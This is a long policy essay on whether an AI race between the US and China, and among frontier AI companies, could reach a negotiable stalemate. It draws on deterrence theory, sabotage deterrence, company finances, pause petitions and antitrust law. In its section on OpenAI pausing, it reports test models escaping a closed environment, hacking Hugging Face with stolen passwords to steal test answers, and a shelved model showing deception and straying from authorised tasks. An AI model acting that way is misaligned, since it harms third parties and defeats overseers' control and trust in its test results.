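If two economies grow by the same percentage each year, the larger one stays the same multiple of the smaller. But AI and robots could change this, because an economy that produces more could build more of its own workers and researchers. Its growth rate might then rise with its size. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, Y, so dY/dt = aY². An economy that starts at size Y₀ then reaches Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t) after t years.

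Suppose one economy starts twice as large as another. If the smaller one initially grows by 5% a year, the larger one initially grows by 10%, and its share of their combined output rises quickly.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 9 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 92% |

The larger economy would become infinite in year ten, so the formula must fail before then, when land, energy or materials run short. It also assumes that each economy's growth depends only on its own size. If the laggard can buy the front-runner's machines or copy its methods, both will accelerate. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other countries traded and shared technology freely enough to grow as one economy, they would start out larger.

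Fearon doubts that a technical lead would quickly give a state a decisive advantage. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, supply chains, training and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Superintelligence could advise these people but could not align their interests. A state might therefore take years to gain much military benefit from its lead, and rivals could use that time to respond. Large numbers of capable robots would weaken this objection for manufacturing, but perhaps not for decisions made in legislatures and ministries.

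### What nuclear weapons prevent

Even overwhelming wealth might not let a state dominate a nuclear-armed rival. In Fearon's view, nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a country destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% as many people as China and 7% as many as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either.

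To remove this protection, a state would need a way to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks advanced AI is unlikely to provide either. A disarming strike would have to find and disable submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation against a real enemy. Even if AI raised the odds of success, leaders might not have good reason to trust its estimate of those odds, and they could lose several cities because of a small error.

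Defence is harder still, he argues, because a rival can adapt to it. The rival can add decoys, make its missiles less predictable or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Russia has already developed new delivery systems, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. With enough time and money, a rival could remain a threat in these ways without superintelligence.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. Superintelligence would therefore give its owner little power to coerce China or the United States over anything that country considered vital.

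Even if Fearon is right, states still have a good deal to compete for. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory or overwhelm a country without nuclear weapons. For example, better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, especially if the defenders had no time to adapt. He also sets aside powers such as mass mind control, because nobody could plan against an AI with unlimited abilities. That is reasonable for making policy, but it doesn't show that such powers are impossible.

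Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Fearon's doubts about a decisive advantage but are less confident about nuclear stability. They worry that AI could make hidden weapons easier to find, threaten the systems that control them, and leave leaders less time to decide. Fearon agrees that states would respond to a weaker deterrent with costly and sometimes dangerous changes to their forces. He expects the deterrent to survive, but a crisis before those changes were complete could still be very dangerous.

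### Acting on a false belief

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the Kreps and Brundage volume, thinks decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than how soon it arrives or what it can do. Leaders who thought a rival was about to gain an unbeatable weapon might attack to prevent it, even if the weapon could never work. A state that had already developed AGI might also attack to keep its monopoly.

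Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, the world may be no safer, because his reasoning can reduce the fear of defeat only if the leaders who make decisions accept it. Zartman's stalemate likewise exists only once the parties believe in it. If Chinese and American leaders both thought that the first superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence, they would have the hopes and fears of a winner-take-all race even if they were wrong.

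Mueller doesn't assume that the side behind would attack. Chinese leaders might let the United States bear the cost of reaching AGI first and then try to put it to better use. Or they might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Either view would give them much less reason to treat an American success as a final defeat.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming, lasting first-mover advantage poses serious risks to the United States. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new military capabilities, whoever reaches AGI first. If rivals expected this to work, they would see less to gain from reaching AGI first, and the United States would be in less danger if they did.

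### When the prize is smaller

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how doubts about the prize affect the decision to race. Two states each choose whether to race. The numbers in the table show how much one of them values each outcome, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for one state | Racers' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
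| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the racers' view, the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. Because a race is dangerous, both states do worse if both race than if neither does, but each would still rather race than hold back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the front-runner may never gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does.

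That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. On the final numbers, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race gives it a reason to race. A state that trusts its rival has a positive reason to hold back only if mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that cooperation on safety and other matters could provide that extra value. They also argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, which the table leaves out because it treats the two choices as independent.

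### Sabotage and a stalemate by denial

Nuclear deterrence would limit what a state could do after winning the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals could stop a state from winning at all. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that the expectation of sabotage deters states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

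If each side can stop the other from winning, the result is a stalemate by denial. How much this lowers a state's expectation of winning depends on whether its rival would notice the project, choose to act and succeed. Suppose two states each think they would have a 70% chance of winning without interference, and each gives its rival an 80% chance at each of those three steps. The rival would then stop the project about 51% of the time, so each state's estimate of its own chance of winning falls to about 34%. The two estimates now add up to 68% instead of 140%, so the states are no longer mutually optimistic.

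The result depends heavily on how confident each state is in its own secrecy and its rival's caution. If each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other would notice and a 50% chance that it would then dare to act, each still puts its own chance of winning at 56%. Those estimates add up to 112%, so with a prize worth 100, the two states would again need joint costs of at least 12 before they could agree on how to share it.

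Some parts of a frontier project are easy to see from outside. For example, Epoch AI can estimate the capacity of the largest data centres in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia. But outsiders can't tell from a building's size what its computers are doing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips eventually to make the largest sites unnecessary. Progress is also hard to judge from the inside. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR noted that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the company's own researchers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). A foreign intelligence service would probably know less than these researchers, so it could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake ordinary research for one.

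A rival that did notice would have strong reasons to act. Mueller, citing work with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, notes that a state losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own programme in return for damage to a better one. The front-runner therefore could not rely on threatening to retaliate in kind, which makes the laggard's threat more believable. It is less clear whether the laggard could carry out its threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security at the leading projects to improve, partly with AI's help, and note that severe, targeted cyberattacks have been rare even in wars between capable states. If covert action stopped working, the laggard's only serious threat would be military force.

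Deterrence also requires both sides to have a similar idea of what would provoke a response. Mueller explains that a precise red line makes a threat more credible but also shows a rival how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike such commitments because they may later want to back down, as American and Russian leaders have repeatedly done over the past decade. In AI, the line would be hard to locate. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed it, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon had reached neither of the company's own thresholds for automated AI research, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Washington and Beijing would have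 to agree on one threshold and then on whether a secretive competitor had passed it.

Escalation is the most dangerous part of the theory. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals probably discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry, but that smaller or ambiguous ones might carry little risk of a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. A victim might be unsure who attacked it, which makes an attack harder to deter and raises the chance of retaliation against the wrong state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a state could strike because it wrongly believed a secret project was close to success. But an uncontrolled race also raises the risk of war, and they cannot say which course is more dangerous.

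Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply to the charge of recklessness that they are describing deterrence and not advocating attacks, just as Cold War strategists who analysed mutual assured destruction were not calling for nuclear war. They think that with careful maintenance the same kind of threat could discourage dangerous AI projects and prevent escalation, and they treat military strikes as a last resort. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't answer the practical objections. Nuclear deterrence involved visible weapons and an unmistakable act to deter, whereas AI rivals would be trying to deter a gradual change in software.

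This stalemate also depends on leaders believing that losing would mean subjugation, a belief that Fearon wants to weaken. That belief would make the threat of sabotage more credible, but it would also increase the danger of a desperate or mistaken attack. If leaders instead thought that nuclear weapons would protect them whoever won, they would have little reason to risk war by sabotaging a rival. Sabotage and nuclear weapons could still work together to limit victory, with sabotage delaying a bid for dominance and nuclear weapons containing one that succeeded. But neither would stop states from competing for smaller advantages.

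Even if both sides accepted that they could block each other, they might not want to negotiate, because the deadlock might not hurt enough, like mutual vulnerability in the Cold War. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence by sabotage to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently, because research on algorithms and chips would continue. Each side could then wait for a better method or a better-protected project that might let it finish the race, instead of giving up that chance in a deal.

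## What AI companies expect to win

An AI company could gain a lot without dominating anyone. If the market for frontier AI is winner-take-all, the company that comes first will collect nearly all the revenue, and its rivals may never earn back what they spent. Executives who expected that would have much the same reason to refuse a deal to slow down as a government that expected a decisive strategic advantage. If they instead expected several companies to prosper, they would lose less by slowing down together, but they would also have little reason to think they were in a stalemate.

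### What would give one company the whole market

A market tends towards a single winner when economies of scale are strong, meaning that the average cost per customer falls as a company grows. Training a frontier model costs the same however many people use it. If two companies each spend $20 billion on training, that is a quarter of revenue for one that brings in $80 billion and four-fifths for one that brings in $25 billion. The larger company can then charge less or train a better model, and take customers from the smaller one.

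Anthropic's accounts partly fit this pattern. In October 2026 the company published its prospectus, the document US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. The figures below are from Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
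| 2023 | $41 million | 1,056% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% |

These shares imply that costs rose from about $7.3 billion in all of 2025 to $7.8 billion in just six months of 2026, but revenue grew much faster. Spreading the cost of training over more customers probably explains part of the change. More efficient models could also explain some of it, but the totals don't separate the two effects.

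Scale produces a single winner only if rivals cannot afford to match it, and so far several can. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November, and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) cited Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out as a reason Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the fundraising as a contest that would decide who wins the battle for computing power. But when several companies can raise sums like these, economies of scale mostly keep out small companies, which points to a market with a few large sellers.

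Having the leading product can also help a company improve it. Users show the company what works and what fails, and in AI the best model can help build the next one. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic makes this second kind of feedback, recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it.

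The feedback has not yet protected Anthropic from a slowdown. By May 2026 its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code it added to its own software. The company's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters, then by 45% in the third, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, although he expects growth to pick up again. Growth of 45% in three months is still fast, but the slowdown suggests that customers notice quickly when a rival's model is better.

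High switching costs would stop them from acting on it. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is around 900%, which means that existing customers spend about nine times as much as they did a year earlier. This measures growth in spending rather than lock-in, and the same customers could be increasing their spending on OpenAI just as fast. Anthropic billed 83% of its 2025 revenue by usage, so many customers can cut back without breaking a contract.

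Market shares have also changed quickly. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Files for IPO After Eclipsing OpenAI Valuation* put Anthropic's share of the business market at 34.4%, up from under 4% just over a year earlier. It credits the figure only to "recent data", so the exact number deserves little weight. If it is roughly right, customers could easily leave the earlier leaders, and they may be able to leave Anthropic just as easily.

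### What keeps the losers in business

Customers have good reason to use several suppliers, because different companies' models can be better at different tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was better at mathematics, and Claude Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering. A business can send each task to the model that does it best or most cheaply. As long as the ranking depends on the task, a company in second place overall can still sell its model for the tasks it does better.

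Imitation limits how long a leader can charge a high price. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the price of matching GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) in about two years. Open-weight models also push prices down, because a customer who can wait half a year can often download something close to what the leader sells now. A leader can still earn a lot from its newest model, but it has to release another leading model every few months to keep doing so.

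The companies also have a stake in each other's success. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $114.5 billion of computing from Google and $44.9 billion from Microsoft, according to Huxiu. Google reportedly owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, and Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to The State of AI, a website about the industry. If Anthropic's models drove Google's off the market, that would hurt Google, but Google would still profit as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder.

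Investors' valuations are harder to interpret. In June, three American companies looked likely to go public within the year at more than $1 trillion each. If only one could win, and each valuation reflected that company's chance of winning, then winning would have to be worth more than $3 trillion. Investors may instead expect all three to do well. Either way, the valuations are poor evidence of mutual optimism, because a pension fund can own shares in all three companies and needn't care which one wins.

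The data point to a market that a few companies share, with frequent changes in their ranking. In *AI*, Michael Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs analyst, compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Coke and Pepsi, and writes that Anthropic used to be Pepsi and has turned into Coke, "for now". Coke and Pepsi have both been profitable for decades. Recursive self-improvement could make the comparison useless, and the companies are spending as if that might happen.

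### From an investor pitch to a prospectus

In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI traded the lead within days, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. The prediction could still come true after 2026, but the best models of 2025 did not give any company a lead that others couldn't close.

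Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a more ordinary ambition in a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later recalled. He said Anthropic would quite likely pass OpenAI in revenue within a year, and that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre. A company can lead in revenue without driving its rivals out of the market, and it has to win that lead again every year to keep it.

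By the time of the prospectus, warnings about falling behind had replaced the promise of an uncatchable lead. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. The company added that capabilities might therefore advance faster than its safety measures.

The change of tone is only weak evidence that Anthropic has changed its mind. A start-up writes a pitch to attract money, whereas lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they list almost anything that could go wrong. In these accounts of the filing, Anthropic tells investors that it might lose, not that nobody can win, and the risk of losing is a good reason to race harder.

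### Calls to slow down together

On 4 June 2026, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed its first papers for the listing, its in-house research institute published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They wrote that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, and that the world would benefit from having the option to slow down. They expected that Anthropic "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and there were a reliable way to verify it.

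Favaro and Clark thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less. It would change who the front-runner was, and whoever carried on while others paused "could inherit the lead". Their argument depends on somebody being able to lead and on the lead being worth having. They believed that stopping alone is futile, which is compatible with believing that Anthropic would win if nobody stopped.

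More than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a similar argument on 28 July in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automated development of AI. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

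The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck. An unofficial copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324.

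Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the ability to pause later, with a third party to support it. A company that signs on those terms gives up nothing that could help it win.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted government to control both the tools and the decision to use them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. In May 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues had already proposed an international body to oversee the most powerful AI projects, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. They also argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. Inspection can make a race safer, or hold it to an agreed speed, while every company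 in it still hopes to win.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The description is apt, but it is a bad sign under ripeness theory, because Zartman associates ripeness with a shift to a game of chicken. That shift is particularly hard for AI companies because a company that stopped alone would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built, whereas a driver who swerves escapes the crash.

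These statements supply part of a way out. Leading figures at rival companies have now said publicly that they are willing to look for a joint solution, though they haven't said that they can't win.

### Two occasions when OpenAI held back

OpenAI unilaterally stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026, after a security breach. It had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased prototype, in a closed environment. The models found an unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers, using stolen passwords and other weaknesses. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

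Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes a narrower pause, in parts of the company's frontier development. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. At the end of July, Altman was already in Washington previewing Astra, the company's next family of models, and GPT-6 Astra came out soon afterwards.

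In September OpenAI again held back a release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. By mid-November OpenAI had instead released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Anthropic's best model at the top of Epoch AI's index.

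A company can evidently stop alone when its own model is the immediate problem and it expects to resume soon. Shelving GPT-6.1 set OpenAI back a few weeks, and Anthropic alone held the record for about one of those weeks. OpenAI sacrificed more than it would have by signing a petition, but it did so to continue the race with a safer model. If its executives had thought the race unwinnable, they would have had little reason to rush out a replacement.

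Pachocki came closer to questioning the race itself. Three days after the release of GPT-6 Astra, he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep expanding responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company that cannot control what it builds may gain little by building it first. But his conclusion was about how fast the companies should go, and he didn't suggest that OpenAI would fail to reach its goal.

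### Whether the companies mean it

Critics immediately questioned Anthropic's motives for proposing a pause. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Holger Mueller of Constellation Research asked whether the company wanted to freeze the status quo to catch up or to keep its lead. Another analyst, Rob Enderle, thought Anthropic was exaggerating its progress to impress investors. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused it of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would hurt its competitors.

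The timing supports the critics, since Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and was about to go public. The promise also carried little risk, because Anthropic would pause only if well-resourced rivals in several countries did the same, which it could expect not to happen. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the statement never mentions China, perhaps the greatest obstacle.

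The companies' actions are better evidence than their offers, and those actions are mixed. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Trump responded in February 2026 by telling all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. That dispute was not about the pace of development, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss on principle. The New York legislator Alex Bores, however, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Such audits are close to what a verified slowdown would need. OpenAI may have had other objections to those bills, but its lobbying is hard to reconcile with its support for the petition.

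Some employees plainly believe their own warnings about AI but disagree about whether to keep building it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger stayed, and he thinks Anthropic is trying its best.

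In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Journalists found the warnings extraordinary by the standards of other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz thought the document played down the danger compared with what Anthropic usually says. If the June statement had been purely a performance for investors, one would expect the prospectus to be at least as dramatic.

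*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the June statement. That is the most plausible reading, since a front-runner can fear the next stage of AI and also notice that a pause would benefit it. The motive matters less than it seems to for the question of a stalemate. Whether the company cynically wants to keep its lead or sincerely fears that a less careful rival will take it, it still thinks it could win.

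### Whether the race hurts

Anthropic has done well financially from the race so far. It made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz calculates that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Its net loss for the first half of the year was about $81 billion, but roughly $72 billion of that came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares, because the company had become much more valuable. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the day it listed, when American stock indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

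Zartman would probably see at most a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate" here. A company in this position may be unable to gain a lasting lead over its rivals, but it has little reason to look for a way out.

Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers could change that. Huxiu puts Anthropic's computing commitments at more than $530 billion over the next eight to ten years, Mills at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion. Spread evenly, the lowest figure is still $53 billion to $66 billion a year. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, most of which would go to suppliers. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing one obligation could trigger defaults on others.

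This pain does not contribute to ripeness, because in a hurting stalemate the pain comes from carrying on. Anthropic has promised so much that it would suffer most if it stopped growing. A company that paused alone would risk that, because its customers could move to a better model within weeks. A pause binding every company would be easier to bear, since each could keep selling its existing models, but it would still disappoint investors who had paid for growth. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, so many people outside the companies would feel that disappointment too.

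However, shareholders could not easily stop Anthropic from pausing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company's directors must weigh the public benefit as well as profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic's leaders are therefore unusually free to make and keep a deal to pause, if they find a partner.

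### The law on agreements between rivals

A deal between AI companies to slow down might be illegal. American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict trade, and a joint promise to delay better products looks much like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests or shared information. A pact to slow down would restrict competition more than either of these.

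Good intentions may not be a defence under competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court held that competition law does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies could point to far greater dangers, and judges might distinguish a pause in research from a ban on price competition, but no company could be sure in advance that they would.

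In September 2026, state legislators urged all frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent checks, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The letter does not protect companies that negotiate such a framework from federal competition law. The employees avoided this problem by petitioning the federal government, since American law generally lets rivals lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. It is therefore hard to tell whether the companies prefer government limits on the pace of development because they want them or because they may not lawfully agree on their own.

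The federal government could remove the obstacle by granting an exemption or by imposing the limits itself. Neither step would bind companies in China, so American companies that agreed to slow down would still need the US and Chinese governments to reach a deal.

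## Whether Washington and Beijing see a stalemate

Washington and Beijing could settle matters that companies cannot settle alone, but ripeness theory implies that neither will bargain seriously unless it believes it is stuck and suffering. Under Zartman's fourth proposition, a researcher tests for this by looking for statements in which the parties say they are in pain, at an impasse and unable to bear further escalation, and by checking those statements against objective evidence such as casualties and money spent. If the parties also indicate that they see a way out, the conflict is ripe.

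Governments' public statements are an imperfect guide to their beliefs. A government that felt stuck might hide it, because admitting it would weaken its position in any talks. One that expected to win might complain about its burdens to gain sympathy. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as giving up sales or tightening an embargo, are harder to fake and deserve more weight than speeches.

### What American officials expect

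In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan contains more than 90 measures, many of them meant to remove regulations, build data centres faster and keep advanced chips from rivals. At the plan's launch, President Trump said America had started the AI race and would win it.

The plan describes a more modest prize than the rhetoric suggests. The administration wrote that whoever had the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could win all that and still be unable to dominate its rivals. But officials who think they are ahead can be just as unwilling to stop competing for market share and military advantage as they would be if they expected to rule the world.

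Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States in the AI talks with China. In April 2026 he dismissed a suggestion that China was catching up rapidly and praised Anthropic's Mythos model as a step that would keep America ahead, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. By June he sounded more worried, calling China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, as reported by Seth (2026) in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *美财长大放厥词*, noted that he ranked this risk above safety and unemployment.

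In the same speech, Bessent said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in the lead, and that America therefore had to keep its lead. This is almost the reverse of Zartman's ripeness theory, which predicts serious talks when both sides have lost hope of victory. An official who reasons like Bessent will take any Chinese offer to talk as proof that the pressure is working and a reason to keep it up.

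The competition is causing some pain in the United States. Guancha, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described strong public opposition to data centres over lost jobs, safety, water use and higher electricity prices. But Washington still treated building them quickly as an urgent matter of national security. The people who set policy towards China are not the ones complaining about electricity bills, and they mostly express a fear of losing, which is also painful but gives them a reason to compete harder.

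Export controls are the best test of whether Washington thinks it can bear further escalation. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Trump administration has kept that aim, with exceptions. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence.

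The H200 exception is hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing else would matter if China won, because a government that believed this would have little reason to sell China any advanced chips. American officials may think the H200 is too weak to change the outcome, or they may want the revenue and influence from the sales. Either way, they are acting as if they expect to stay ahead for a long time and do not see an impasse.

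Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November is the fullest official statement on a way out of a stalemate. He said the new dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times. He also warned that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text the Treasury released, includes detailed promises on soybeans, coal and tariffs. Its account of the AI dialogue covers testing, human control and alerts, but no limits on what either country may build.

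### What Chinese officials expect

In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the government has not withdrawn it. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" in the next five-year plan to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other technologies. China's leaders would be unlikely to make closing the chip gap a national priority if they thought it could not be closed.

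Chinese officials do express pain, but they blame it on American policy. At talks in Geneva in 2024, they complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. That July, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published after Xi's visit to Washington, argues that technological and trade barriers raise costs and hold back both countries' industries, and calls on both countries to abandon zero-sum thinking. It implies that Washington should lift its barriers, after which China could compete better.

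Pain can also make a side resist harder. Zartman warns that pressure tends to worsen each side's image of the other, and that people who believe in their cause may treat suffering as a reason to keep struggling. Washington's chip controls seem to have had this effect. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought it was probably "many years behind" on them. He has an interest in exaggerating the American lead, but his account fits the Chinese Communist Party's call for breakthroughs.

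If the reported shortage of orders is real, it is evidence of what Beijing expects, because importing H200s in large numbers would give China computing power years before it could make as much itself. A government that expected someone to win the AI race outright within two or three years would want those chips now. One that expected a long contest, and feared that Washington would cut off its supply partway through, might prefer to accept weaker chips and protect its own industry.

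Experts disagree about whether China is trying to build superintelligence. Many think its leaders care more about diffusion, the spread of useful AI through factories, hospitals and offices. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 supports this view. It aims for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Such a policy might be wise if, as Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely, which were not always the countries that invented it.

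Others point to the stated goals of Chinese companies and institutes. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. The stated purpose of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020 with state support, is human-like general AI. A government can encourage this research without staking the country's future on it, and it can want both diffusion and superintelligence.

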